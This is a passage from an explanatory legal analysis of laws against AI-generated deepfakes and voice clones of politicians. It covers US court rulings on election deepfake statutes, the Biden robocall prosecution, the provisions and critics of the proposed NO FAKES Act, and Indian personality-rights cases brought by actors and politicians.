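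The most recent ruling, from Montana, concerned campaign flyers. A political committee called Accountability in State Government had altered photographs of legislative candidates, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices opened an investigation, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The commissioner later said he would dismiss the complaints, but Judge Susan Watters still ruled that Montana's AI campaign ad law probably violates the First Amendment. She limited her order to the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel. Seven weeks before polling day, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reported that the order allowed them to run the advertisements they had planned for the general election.

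Despite the states' losses so far, Minnesota's law is still in force, and it is the closest of these laws to a consent rule. Within certain periods before an election, it is a crime there to share a realistic fake of someone without their consent if the sharer intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. A first offence carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, according to FindLaw. A candidate for state or local office who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or the office.

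Kohls challenged this law too, alongside Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reshared his Harris video without the parody label. Chief Judge Colloton, writing in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026) for the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, found that Kohls had no standing. He could not show that the law threatened him, because a reasonable person would not take a video labelled as parody for real. Franson did have standing, since the unlabelled video might well fool people, and the record included evidence that a sitting governor and a US senator had thought it realistic. She lost because she had waited more than sixteen months to ask for an injunction against a law she had voted for.

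The court did not address whether the law is constitutional, and X's separate challenge has not settled the question either. In December 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota found that X had not shown the law could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). That finding disposed of X's Section 230 claim and left its First Amendment claim on hold. The Minnesota cases therefore do not prove that a deepfake ban can survive the First Amendment.

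The Minnesota case exposes a disagreement among courts about labels. The parody label on Kohls's video took it outside Minnesota's law, and the courts saw no hardship in that. Judges in California and Hawaii treated a compulsory label as a serious burden on the joke. The difference is partly that Kohls had chosen the label and its size himself. The next test may come in New Mexico, where the Babylon Bee sued in August 2026 over a law that exempts satire from its ban on deceptive media only if the satire carries an AI disclaimer, according to The Washington Times (2026).

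Satirists challenge these laws in court, but people who forge a candidate's voice to trick voters do not, because they want to avoid being identified. Judges have therefore ruled on the laws in the cases where they are hardest to defend. Most of the laws would also do little for an official who is not on a ballot. Hawaii's applied only to advertisements about a candidate or a ballot question, so a governor in the middle of a term could not have used it against a fake about something else, such as a flood or a strike.

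### Rules against posing as someone else

Laws about deception in particular settings are on firmer legal ground because they target what the impostor does to the listener. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed. On 8 February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The restriction depends on the consent of the person called, so it applies whether or not the official approved the clone.

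The rule does not cover voice messages sent through apps such as Signal in the way it covers automated telephone calls. Political campaigns may also send a limited number of recorded calls to home landlines without the recipient's consent if they identify themselves, though a campaign that cloned a rival's voice would presumably not want to identify itself.

Section 912 of the federal criminal code also makes it a crime to pretend to be an officer or employee of the United States and either act in that role or use it to demand or obtain something of value. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The statute long predates voice cloning and applies with or without it. It fits the person who posed as Marco Rubio on Signal very well, even if the impostor wanted information and not money. In United States v. Lepowitch (1943), the Supreme Court held that an earlier version of the statute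 covered men who had pretended to be FBI agents to find out where somebody was, because they had sought by deceit to make a person do something she would not otherwise have done.

Section 912 is a poor fit for fake videos on social networks because someone who posts a clip of a cabinet secretary usually does not claim to be the secretary. It also does not protect governors, mayors or state legislators, who have to rely on state law. Only the government can prosecute under it, though an impersonated official can report the crime.

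### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It opened with one of his favourite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and urged Democrats to save their votes for November, although voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic Party chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. His name was not on the ballot because the national party wanted South Carolina to vote first and New Hampshire had refused to wait.

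Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals, arranged the call. The Phillips campaign said it had not known about the call. Kramer paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with software from ElevenLabs, which later recreated Jennifer Wexton's voice for her. Kramer admitted responsibility and said he wanted to warn the country about AI. Biden won the primary easily on write-in votes, so the call probably did not change the result, though nobody knows how many people stayed home because of it.

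In September 2024, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for spoofing, which means sending false caller ID information to deceive or cause harm. The fine was not for cloning the president's voice, and the spoofing law would have applied equally if Kramer had hired a human impressionist. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had already agreed to pay $1 million.

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression, a felony, and for impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour. His lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not sanctioned it. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never named Biden and Biden had not entered the race in New Hampshire. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every charge. Juries do not give reasons, so we cannot know whether the jurors accepted those arguments or believed he had meant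 to raise an alarm.

The acquittal casts some doubt on the narrow kind of law that Judge Mendez recommended to California. He gave messages that mislead people about voting as an example of speech a state may ban. New Hampshire had such a ban, a recording of the message, and a defendant who admitted sending it. The state now has a statute on deceptive election media, which *Is This Real?* lists along with those of New York and New Jersey.

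Biden himself had almost no grounds to sue. Kramer was not selling anything, so the right of publicity did not apply in any ordinary sense, and saying that a politician wants people to save their votes is not defamatory. Like any other citizen, Biden could ask regulators and prosecutors to act.

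## What would the NO FAKES Act change?

The NO FAKES Act would probably have given Biden a claim of his own against Kramer, which he lacked in New Hampshire. The bill's full name is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act, and Congress has not passed it. It would give people a federal right to decide who may publish digital replicas of them. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the current text in June 2026, and it appears after the struck-out original in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

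### The same right for a senator and a singer

The right would belong to every individual, famous or not. It would cover any newly created, highly realistic, computer-generated voice or image that is readily identifiable as a particular person, in a recording or transmission in which that person did not perform. It would also cover a genuine recording if somebody has materially altered its "fundamental character". If an editor uses AI to add the word "not" to a governor's promise, a court ought to treat even that small change as fundamental, because it reverses the promise.

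The bill has no separate rule for public officials. A senator would need to show that the defendant published the replica and knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that she had not authorised it. She would not need to show that it advertised anything, as the right of publicity usually requires, or that it damaged her reputation, as defamation law requires. The knowledge requirement resembles the actual malice rule from New York Times v. Sullivan but is much easier to satisfy, because even a satirist who expects nobody to believe the clip knows that the senator did not authorise it.

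The senator could sue even over a flattering fake, such as a clip in which she endorses a popular bill she opposes. Liability under the NO FAKES Act depends on consent, so the Act avoids the one-sidedness that Judge Mendez criticised in California's AB 2839. However, it is more vulnerable to his other criticism, about harm, because it does not require the replica to cause harm.

The bill would restrict publishing a replica, but not making one and showing it to nobody. It would also restrict tools built mainly to copy a specifically identified person without permission, while protecting suppliers of general-purpose tools. The most important provision for platforms classifies the bill as intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230. Section 230 does not protect platforms from intellectual property claims, so they would lose the defence that defeated California's AB 2655.

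### Licences that outlast a term of office

An official who wants a replica would have to sign a written licence. The bill as introduced let a representative sign for a living person, but the committee removed that option, so a chief of staff could not sign for a senator. The licence must give a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses and can last no more than ten years.

If Anila Bisha's contract had come under these rules, a licence for "the assistant on the e-Albania portal" would have been valid but would not have covered the ministerial job. A licence for "government digital services" might have been too vague to be valid, which gives the licensee a good reason to be precise.

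The bill leaves script approval and any right to withdraw early to the contract. A licence does not automatically end when an official leaves office, although it can last ten years, longer than a senator's six-year term. Recordings made under a licence can still be used after it expires if the use fits its terms. This suits a city archive that holds a former mayor's announcements, but a party could also keep replaying a former leader's endorsement unless the licence forbids it.

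People could not sell the right during their lifetime, and creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy. At death it would pass to heirs for ten years, with five-year renewals for up to 70 years. To renew, the heirs would have to show authorised public use of the voice or likeness within the previous two years. The committee made this easier by counting any commercially available recording or film of the person, so the heirs of almost any president could renew. They could also license new speeches in the dead president's voice. This makes sense for a singer's heirs, who want royalties, but it would let a politician's children authorise speeches expressing opinions the politician never held.

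### What people could publish without permission

The bill excludes replicas in genuine news and public affairs coverage, if the replica is the subject of the story or materially relevant to it. It also excludes documentaries and historical or biographical works, including partly fictional ones, unless they create a false impression that the recording is authentic. Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody are excluded if they are "bona fide" and the use serves the public interest. Fleeting uses and advertisements for the excluded works are also excluded. None of these exclusions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

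Unlike section 3344(d) of California's Civil Code, the bill does not exempt political campaigns, so a campaign that uses a replica of its opponent in an attack advertisement would have to rely on the exclusion for commentary and criticism. According to Inserra (2026) in *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Senator Peter Welch argued at the committee's June meeting that the country needed the bill to stop an AI advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint, because the advertisement "was not satire". Balint is a House co-sponsor of the bill, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*.

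Even if Welch was right about the advertisement, it could still be criticism, but it is unclear whether that criticism would be "bona fide". A judge could decide that inventing a quotation for an opponent is not genuine criticism, or that it is, because exaggeration is normal in campaigns and voters allow for it. No court has had to decide this, so a campaign lawyer would have to guess.

Under the bill, publishers could not defend a replica by showing that they had disclosed the use of AI or said the replica was unauthorised. Christopher Kohls's Kamala Harris video fell outside Minnesota's law because he labelled it as parody. Under the NO FAKES Act he would have to prove that it was parody, though the label could be evidence of what he intended.

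The rule that labeling a replica as fake is no defense makes sense for singers, because a fake song competes with the real ones even if everybody knows it is fake. An official's complaint is usually that people believed the clip, and a clear label makes that much less likely. The rule is therefore hard to justify for replicas of politicians, except where the label is too small to see or easy to crop out.

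### A disputed clip of a senator

Suppose that on 20 October, two weeks before an election on 3 November, an anonymous account posts a 30-second clip on a video-sharing site in which a digital replica of a senator tells donors that she has never read a bill. The uploader considers the clip satire, but the senator's staff think voters will believe it.

On 21 October her office sends a notice to the agent the site has registered with the Copyright Office. The notice identifies the senator, the clip and the sender, and states a good-faith belief that the clip is an unauthorised replica and that no exclusion applies. Her staff must declare under penalty of perjury that they have her authority. They do not have to supply evidence, and no judge reviews the notice.

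The site could ignore the notice, but it would lose its safe harbour. To keep that protection, it would have to remove the clip as soon as feasible and tell the senator's office and the uploader.

The site must also remove later copies that match the clip's digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file to identify it. This duty covers only copies that users upload after the site has processed the notice, so the senator's office would need to report any that were already there. It is narrower than Inserra's claim that platforms would have to filter out all current and future content containing the replica.

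Fingerprinting may not achieve much. The bill's first example of a fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if someone crops the video or saves it in another format. A site may use a more tolerant method if that method is almost certain not to confuse one piece of material with another. People who want to keep a clip online could post slightly altered versions, as the advertisers behind the fake Carney videos did. Matching also ignores context, so a site could remove an identical file that a fact-checker reposted.

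On 23 October the uploader sends a counter-notice. The uploader has to sign it by hand in front of a notary, give an address, telephone number and email address, explain briefly why the clip is lawful, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. If the site is willing to restore the clip, it must send a copy of the counter-notice to the senator's office, so an anonymous critic who wants the clip back has to reveal their identity to the senator they criticised.

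The site may restore the clip but does not have to, and it must wait at least 14 days after receiving the counter-notice. The earliest possible date is 6 November, three days after the election. If the senator sues, the clip must come down again or stay down. The bill adapts its takedown system from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which is more favorable to uploaders. Under the DMCA, a site that wants protection from the uploader's claims must normally restore the material within 14 business days of a counter-notice, unless the copyright owner sues.

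The senator's office also takes a risk. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a material fact in a notice or counter-notice owes at least $25,000, and the bill treats a failure to consider the exclusions in good faith as a knowing misrepresentation. The digital rights group CDT (2025) objected that an earlier, weaker version required a good-faith review of whether the imagery was a digital replica but still endangered fair use and other protected speech. The new penalty might deter careless notices from large companies, but a senator with a lawyer on staff can easily document that someone considered whether the clip was satire.

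The same $25,000 penalty applies to an uploader who files a bad counter-notice. An uploader who never contests the removal and later loses a lawsuit owes $5,000 in statutory damages for the clip. This difference makes it rational for many people with a decent satire argument not to contest the removal.

The senator can learn who posted the clip without waiting for a counter-notice. Her office can ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena, attaching the notice and a sworn statement that it will use the uploader's identity only to protect her rights. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena, and the site must hand over whatever identifying information it has. Inserra objects that no judge weighs the claim against the speaker's interest in anonymity. The objection is serious because disclosure exposes a constituent who used a real email address but not a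 fraudster who opened the account with false details.

### What a violation costs

A person who wins a case can choose statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss. The amount depends on who published the replica and, for platforms, on whether they tried in good faith to follow the takedown rules.

| Who is liable | Statutory damages for one clip | With 120 instances | With 400 instances |
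|---|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort | $25,000 per work | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| A platform that made no good-faith effort | $5,000 per instance, up to $750,000 per work | $600,000 | $750,000 |

An instance is each time a replica is displayed, copied or transmitted without authorisation, or the platform makes it available. The platform in the last row reaches the cap at 150 instances. Without the cap, 400 instances would cost it $2 million. If a court counted every viewing as a display, almost any popular clip would reach the cap within minutes.

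The winner receives actual damages plus the publisher's profits from the replica if that total is greater. Officials will rarely have large losses to prove, but profits could matter in fraud cases. If an American official had appeared in the advertisement that Judy Skene saw, that official could have claimed any of the fraudsters' takings that a court traced to the replica. Skene could not have sued under the Act, because the right belongs to the person shown. Her own fraud claim would have been against the same people, so she might have had to compete with the official for any money they had left.

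Courts may add punitive damages for wilful violations. A successful plaintiff automatically recovers attorney's fees, while a successful defendant recovers them only if the plaintiff sued in bad faith.

Inserra repeats a technology trade association's estimate that about 1,300 uploads could expose one service to more than $1 billion. The total would be nearly that, $975 million, if the uploads involved 1,300 separate works, each at the $750,000 cap, and the platform had made no good-faith effort to comply. A platform that had made the effort would owe $25,000 per work, or $32.5 million. That is still a lot of money for a small service, and even the lower amount gives platforms a strong incentive to remove clips, since the bill prescribes no penalty for removing a lawful one.

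The committee's text lowers the penalty for some honest mistakes. A platform with a registered agent owes only actual damages if it reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. This helps a site that mistook a fake for a genuine recording, but not one that knew the clip was a replica and reasonably but wrongly believed it was satire. With political clips, a platform is most likely to make the second mistake.

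### Private calls and state election laws

Blackburn has presented the bill as a remedy for online scams, but it probably does not cover the most worrying kind of impersonation of officials, which happens in private messages and calls. The bill applies to the "public display, distribution, transmission, or communication" of a replica and to "otherwise making available to the public". The word "otherwise" suggests that every item on the list has to reach the public. The fake Rubio voicemails went to individual people on Signal, so they were not public in any ordinary sense. The Zoom call in which a fake Singaporean prime minister spoke to one victim would fall outside the Act for the same reason.

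Thousands of New Hampshire voters received the Biden robocall, and a court would probably regard that as distribution to the public. Biden could then have sued Kramer under the act without proving damage to his reputation. The statutory damages would have been $5,000, compared with the FCC's $6 million fine, although a court could have added punitive damages and attorney's fees.

The bill would preempt state claims that protect a person's voice or likeness against digital replicas in expressive works. It exempts claims under three kinds of state law: laws existing on 2 January 2025 that cover digital replicas, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act; statutes of any date that specifically regulate sexually explicit or election-related replicas; and older laws on tools that can produce replicas. The bill would therefore not preempt Minnesota's statute on election deepfakes, and states could keep passing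 new ones.

The law firm O'Melveny reads the exemptions the same way. Another firm, Fenwick, expects the Act to largely preempt the existing patchwork of state laws, which is hard to reconcile with an exemption for laws that already exist. The trade group NetChoice complains, with better reason, that the bill fails to create a uniform national standard. The exemption also doesn't protect the state laws from First Amendment challenges, and judges have already ruled against several of them on that ground.

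The NO FAKES Act would leave states less freedom to protect officials between elections. If a state passed a law in 2027 allowing a governor to sue over a fake video announcement about a flood, the Act would probably preempt the claim wherever a court considered the video an expressive work. The governor would have to use the federal right instead.

### From the Copyright Office to the Senate floor

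The bill began as a discussion draft in 2023. At a Senate hearing in April 2024, six witnesses urged lawmakers to balance free speech against artists' control of their likenesses, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026). In written testimony, one of the witnesses, the law professor Lisa Ramsey (2024), said that Congress could regulate the unauthorised use of someone's likeness in fraud, obscenity, child pornography and misleading advertising, because the First Amendment does not protect such speech, but warned that the proposed right went further.

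In July 2024 the Copyright Office published a report recommending a federal law on digital replicas. It advised Congress to protect everyone, to make people liable for knowingly distributing replicas as well as creating them, and to let people license the right but not sell it. The bill's sponsors adopted all of this. The Office also advised against a fixed list of exceptions and suggested that courts weigh several factors in each case. The sponsors chose a list instead, and this has become one of the main objections to the bill.

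Senators introduced a first version the same month and a second in April 2025, and neither passed. They introduced the third, S. 4591, on 20 May 2026, with a counter-notice procedure and an exemption for libraries and archives. On 18 June the Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote. The committee also adopted an amendment protecting publishers whose replica happens to resemble a person who is not well known, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Four senators, including Ted Cruz of Texas, said they still had concerns. The bill's supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, YouTube and TikTok.

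On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the bill's leading Republican sponsor, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz objected, asking whether the bill might catch satire from The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump often shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and would target scams that are plainly illegal offline. Chris Coons of Delaware, the lead sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, offered to work with Blackburn but kept his objection.

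### Would it silence satire?

Some of Cruz's examples are stronger than others. The Onion publishes satire, which the bill explicitly excludes, and a court would very probably protect it. Many of the images Trump shares are of himself, and he can authorise those. Realistic fakes of his opponents are harder to judge, because the exclusion depends on whether a court considers them bona fide commentary.

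Civil liberties groups worry more about what happens before a case reaches court. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups wrote to the committee in June that the bill would create a "heckler's veto", according to CyberScoop's *Congress tees up No FAKES Act, aiming at AI-generated deepfakes*. Under such a veto, public figures could flood platforms with complaints about content they dislike, and the platforms would remove it to be safe. Mullin (2026), in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, argued for the Foundation that a bill aimed at harmful impersonation would make lawful speech easier to suppress.

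Coons answered at the committee meeting that the bill protects parody, satire, documentaries and newscasts, and includes a counter-notice process. He was right about the exclusions, but they do not require a platform to keep anything online, and the platform decides whether to restore material after a counter-notice. Experience with the DMCA also supports the critics. Inserra cites studies that found 5% to 70% of takedown reports were false or improper. The range is too wide to predict a rate for the NO FAKES Act, but even a rate near the low end would affect many lawful clips during a campaign.

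The coalition's example is a 2023 AI image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, which the coalition argued would be illegal to post until nearly 2100. This assumes that his heirs would renew the right every five years and that the image is not parody. Renewal would be easy. It is less clear whether the image is parody, because it was funny without obviously commenting on anything, and the bill has no exclusion for harmless jokes.

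The free speech group FIRE raised a similar worry about the 2025 version in *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*. It gave the hypothetical example of a teacher facing thousands of dollars in damages for showing fourth-graders a realistic video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. The 2026 text addresses most of this concern by excluding accredited nonprofit schools and their employees when they have no commercial purpose. FIRE's broader point, that politicians would gain leverage over how the media portray them, still holds because officials could use a quick removal procedure without first showing that anyone was deceived.

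The sponsors could answer much of this criticism with a narrower rule for officials. It could require them to show that reasonable viewers would take a clip as real, and require platforms to restore clips promptly after a valid counter-notice. Officials could still act against convincing fabrications, while Kohls's labelled videos would be safe. Neither change would help with private calls, which the bill would still leave to fraud and impersonation law.

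Cruz's objection stopped the Senate from passing the bill by a faster procedure, but Senate leaders could still schedule an ordinary debate and vote. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

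## How do Indian courts protect the voice and likeness of politicians?

An Indian politician can already ask a judge for much of what the NO FAKES Act would give an American senator. India has no statute on personality rights. Judges have built the protection from other branches of law, mostly in suits brought by film stars, and politicians have recently started to seek it too, with mixed results. On 8 May 2026 a judge of the Delhi High Court barred unknown people from imitating one member of parliament's voice for any "political" purpose. Thirteen days later another judge of the same court heard a nearly identical request from a second member and doubted that the case involved personality rights at all.

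### Privacy, passing off and copyright

India's Supreme Court has interpreted Article 21 of the constitution, which protects life and personal liberty, to include rights to privacy, dignity and reputation. The main early case is R. Rajagopal v. State of Tamil Nadu (1994). A Tamil magazine wanted to print the autobiography of Auto Shankar, a murderer awaiting execution, which described his dealings with officials. A senior prison official told the magazine not to print it. The Supreme Court held that officials could not block publication in advance, and that the magazine could print whatever public records already showed. It also held that anyone who uses a person's name or likeness without consent, in an advertisement or elsewhere, violates that person's privacy.

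The Court gave public officials less protection. They cannot sue over reports of how they carry out their duties, even inaccurate ones, unless they prove that the publisher recklessly disregarded the truth. This rule is close to the American one in New York Times v. Sullivan. Neither would protect someone who passes off a cloned voice as genuine, but the Indian rule should protect satirists, because they do not claim to be reporting facts.

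In K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India (2017), nine judges of the Supreme Court confirmed unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right. In an opinion that no other judge joined, Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul added that people may stop others from using their names and images commercially without consent. He did not discuss political uses.

People hold constitutional rights mainly against the state, so lawyers suing a private party such as a T-shirt seller rely on passing off, the civil wrong of misleading customers about who makes or endorses the goods. In D.M. Entertainment v. Baby Gift House (2010), the Delhi High Court ruled against shops that sold dolls resembling the pop singer Daler Mehndi. Lawyers often add a copyright claim, since copyright law gives actors and singers some control over recordings of their performances. Copyright does not cover a face or a name, though lawyers sometimes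 argue as if it did.

Two later Delhi High Court rulings are in tension. In Titan Industries v. Ramkumar Jewellers (2012), a jeweller had copied an advertisement in which the film stars Amitabh and Jaya Bachchan promoted Titan's jewellery. The judge held that celebrities need to show only that they have a right in their identity and that the public can recognise them, without proving that the advertisement deceived anybody.

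In Digital Collectibles v. Galactus Funware (2023), a company with exclusive rights to sell digital player cards of certain cricketers tried to stop a rival's fantasy game from using the players' names and images. Justice Amit Bansal refused. He held that nobody owns public facts about players, and that people may use a famous person's name or image for satire, news, art and similar purposes. He also thought judges should test publicity claims against freedom of speech and the rules of passing off, which require a misrepresentation.

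A politician who wants to stop a joke would cite *Titan*, and the person who made the joke would cite *Galactus*. Since a single judge decided each case, the next judge has some freedom to choose which to follow.

### From complaint to takedown

The Bollywood actor Anil Kapoor's 2023 suit is the model for AI cases. He complained about people who sold merchandise bearing his face, falsely advertised him as a motivational speaker and shared pictures of him altered with AI, according to SFLC.in's *Anil Kapoor v. Simply Life India*. Justice Prathiba Singh granted an injunction against 16 named entities and "the world at large", according to Naik Naik & Co.'s *Delhi HC's Protection To Anil Kapoor; A Landmark Order On Personality Rights* (2023). She also protected his catchphrase, "Jhakaas", and barred the use of AI to morph his image for money, according to Film Information's *Court Gives Anil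 Kapoor Relief in Form of Restraint Order* (2023).

A more recent case involves Akira Nandan, a 21-year-old student and the son of Pawan Kalyan, a film star who is now deputy chief minister of the state of Andhra Pradesh. A studio had made an hour-long AI film with a replica of Nandan as the romantic lead, and the Telugu version had over 1.1 million views on YouTube.

Nandan's lawyers sued the studio, the platforms and unknown uploaders, whom Indian courts call "John Doe" or "Ashok Kumar". The lawyers sought an interim injunction, a court order that restrains conduct before trial. To get one, a plaintiff must persuade the judge that the claim looks sound at first sight, that refusing the order would do more harm than granting it, and that money could not repair the damage. The judge can grant the order without hearing the other side if waiting would defeat its purpose.

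On 23 January 2026, Justice Tushar Rao Gedela protected Akira Nandan's voice and likeness in *Mr Akira Desai Alias Akira Nandan vs Sambhawaami Studios Llp & Ors* (Gedela, 2026). He banned the film at issue and any other use of Nandan's name, face, voice or gestures without his consent, "for any commercial and/or personal gain and/or otherwise". He attached a list of links for the defendants to remove. Meta had to give its users 72 hours to take down their posts, then remove any that remained. It also had three weeks to hand over those users' subscriber details and login addresses. Lawyers for Google and Meta told the court that the companies would comply.

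Much of this was sensible, since the studio had put a young man into invented love scenes. But the list also included clips of him walking beside a cheetah and farming with his father. Gedela quoted a passage from D.M. Entertainment warning that publicity rights can suppress caricature and parody, but made no exception for either. He also reasoned that the studio's decision to make an AI film about Nandan was proof of his distinctive persona. By that reasoning, being faked is enough to show that someone has a persona worth protecting. Hogan Lovells' *Akira Nandan v. Sambhawaami Studios LLP & Ors* (2026) describes the decision a little more narrowly, as covering people who are not celebrities but have a "noticeable presence" in entertainment.

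Judges are more willing to act without a full hearing because complaints to platforms often fail. In the Delhi High Court case *Ankur Warikoo & Anr. v. John Doe & Ors* (2025), Warikoo, a personal finance writer, had found Instagram videos in which a replica of him offered stock tips. He reported them to Meta and to the police, who closed his complaint without giving reasons. A government committee that hears appeals about platforms sent him back to Meta. Meta had removed two of three copies of the same video, one of them after almost 66,000 views, and left the third up. Justice Bansal, who had refused the cricket company's request in Galactus, ordered Meta to remove the posts on Warikoo's list within 36 hours.

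### Politicians who won

Shashi Tharoor is an opposition member of parliament and a former under-secretary-general of the United Nations. While campaigning in the Kerala state elections in March 2026, he found videos in which a clone of his voice praised Pakistan's diplomacy as "absolute brilliance". Fact-checkers debunked them and platforms removed some, but the videos kept reappearing, according to LiveLaw's *Delhi High Court Passes Order Protecting Personality Rights*.

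In the Delhi High Court's *Shashi Tharoor v. Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026), Justice Mini Pushkarna ruled for Tharoor. She ordered X to block one link and Meta to keep blocking the Instagram links it had disabled that morning. She also barred the unknown makers of the content from imitating his voice, his "signature oratorical cadence" or his "highly refined vocabulary" in synthetic media for any "commercial, political, or malicious purpose".

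The makers had invented a quotation on a sensitive subject and passed it off as Tharoor's during an election campaign. That was reason enough to act, but Pushkarna went much further. She held that Tharoor has exclusive control over his personality and that nobody may imitate any part of it without his express consent. Taken literally, this would let him stop any impressionist in India from imitating him. She did not discuss the rule in Rajagopal that officials get less protection in their public duties.

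Pawan Kalyan, Nandan's father, had gone to the same court in December 2025. Justice Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora first sent his complaint to the platforms and gave them a week to decide on it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Pawan Kalyan's personality rights*. Her 22 December order in *Mr Konidala Pawan Kalyan vs Ashok Kumar John Doe & Ors* (Arora, 2025) barred several businesses from selling goods with his name or face on them. It also restrained two AI services, one of which had a page called "Pawan Kalyan AI Voice". The Bombay High Court had granted the singer Arijit Singh a similar order against a voice tool in 2024.

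Arora was more cautious about removing AI-generated clips from YouTube. Google's lawyer argued that some were parody and that the captions made it obvious they came from AI. She left three clips up until she could hear from the uploaders, because she found them neither derogatory nor obnoxious and could not tell whether anyone had made them for money. She also let some Instagram accounts in Kalyan's name stay up if their owners labelled them as fan accounts.

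Arora ordered Google and Meta to supply subscriber details and login addresses for the links on Kalyan's list, including the clips and accounts she had left up. She needed to identify the uploaders to give them a hearing, but the order also entitled Kalyan, a deputy chief minister, to learn who had posted clips that the judge considered inoffensive.

Gautam Gambhir, a former cricketer and former member of parliament who now coaches the men's national team, complained in March 2026 of fake resignation announcements, morphed videos and unlicensed merchandise. Justice Jyoti Singh gave the platforms 36 hours to remove the listed links, according to Supreme Today's *Delhi High Court Protects Personality Rights Against AI Misuse and Deepfakes* (2026). She treated him much as other judges had treated film stars, and his time in parliament did not visibly affect her order.

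### Raghav Chadha's 52 items

Raghav Chadha represents Punjab in the upper house of parliament. In April 2026 he and several colleagues left the Aam Aadmi Party for the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party, and people online accused him of selling himself. Chadha sued the unknown makers of AI videos and altered images, along with Meta, other platforms and two government departments. His lawyers asked for an injunction that matched Tharoor's almost word for word, including the phrase "highly refined vocabulary".

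Justice Subramonium Prasad doubted Chadha's case from the start, remarking at the hearing on 21 May that the posts looked like criticism of a political decision, according to *Prima Facie No Personality Right Involved* (Ojha, 2026). He distinguished Tharoor's case, in which the judge had protected the way Tharoor speaks. Meta's lawyer pointed out that many of Chadha's screenshots came from newspapers or supported him, and that many did not contain his photograph. Chadha's lawyer answered that a story about trading his position for money "can't be criticism", and said he was seeking an interim order only against the defamatory posts.

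Prasad ruled on 1 July in the Delhi High Court's *Raghav Chadha v. Ashok Kumar John Doe and Ors* (2026). Chadha's lawyer was not pressing the personality claim at this stage, so Prasad left the four requests that depended on it undecided. His provisional view was that the suit had nothing to do with personality rights. He also read those rights more narrowly than Pushkarna did. He thought a plaintiff must show that the use of their identity would cause confusion and make people think they had endorsed something.

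That left defamation, where Indian judges are supposed to be very reluctant to act before trial. In Bloomberg v. Zee (2024), the Supreme Court warned judges against blocking a publication before trial, especially without hearing the publisher, unless the material is malicious or "palpably false". Prasad relied on that warning and on older cases, including Rajagopal, about the criticism that people in public life must tolerate.

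He then went through 52 items and found that most were satire about Chadha's political decisions, which were likely to attract "both bouquets and brickbats". He left 46 up and described the other six as explicit, profane and vulgar. He gave two of the platforms two weeks to remove those six and to give Chadha the subscriber details and login records of the accounts behind them. He also barred the unknown makers from posting the same items elsewhere. The judge did not grant Chadha's requests for removal within 24 hours and for a standing right to have new links taken down without going back to him.

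Prasad's treatment of the 46 items is the best protection that Indian political satirists have had in these cases. His reason for removing the other six is weaker. The Supreme Court's test concerns malice and falsehood, and a vulgar joke may involve neither. A vulgarity test would also leave up a polite, convincing fake clip of Chadha confessing to a bribe. Prasad wrote that some of the items "reek of malice" but did not describe any of them. He also did not consider whether viewers would mistake any of the 52 for real, although that was the main harm in Tharoor's case.

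### The prime minister's mother

The Patna High Court gave Modi stronger protection than another court gave Chadha, in a case that Modi did not bring. On 10 September 2025, the Bihar branch of the opposition Congress party posted a 36-second video in which Modi dreams that his late mother is criticising his politics. The party had labelled the video "AI GENERATED", and Bihar was weeks away from a state election (Mishra, 2025, *Patna HC orders Congress to take down AI-generated video*).

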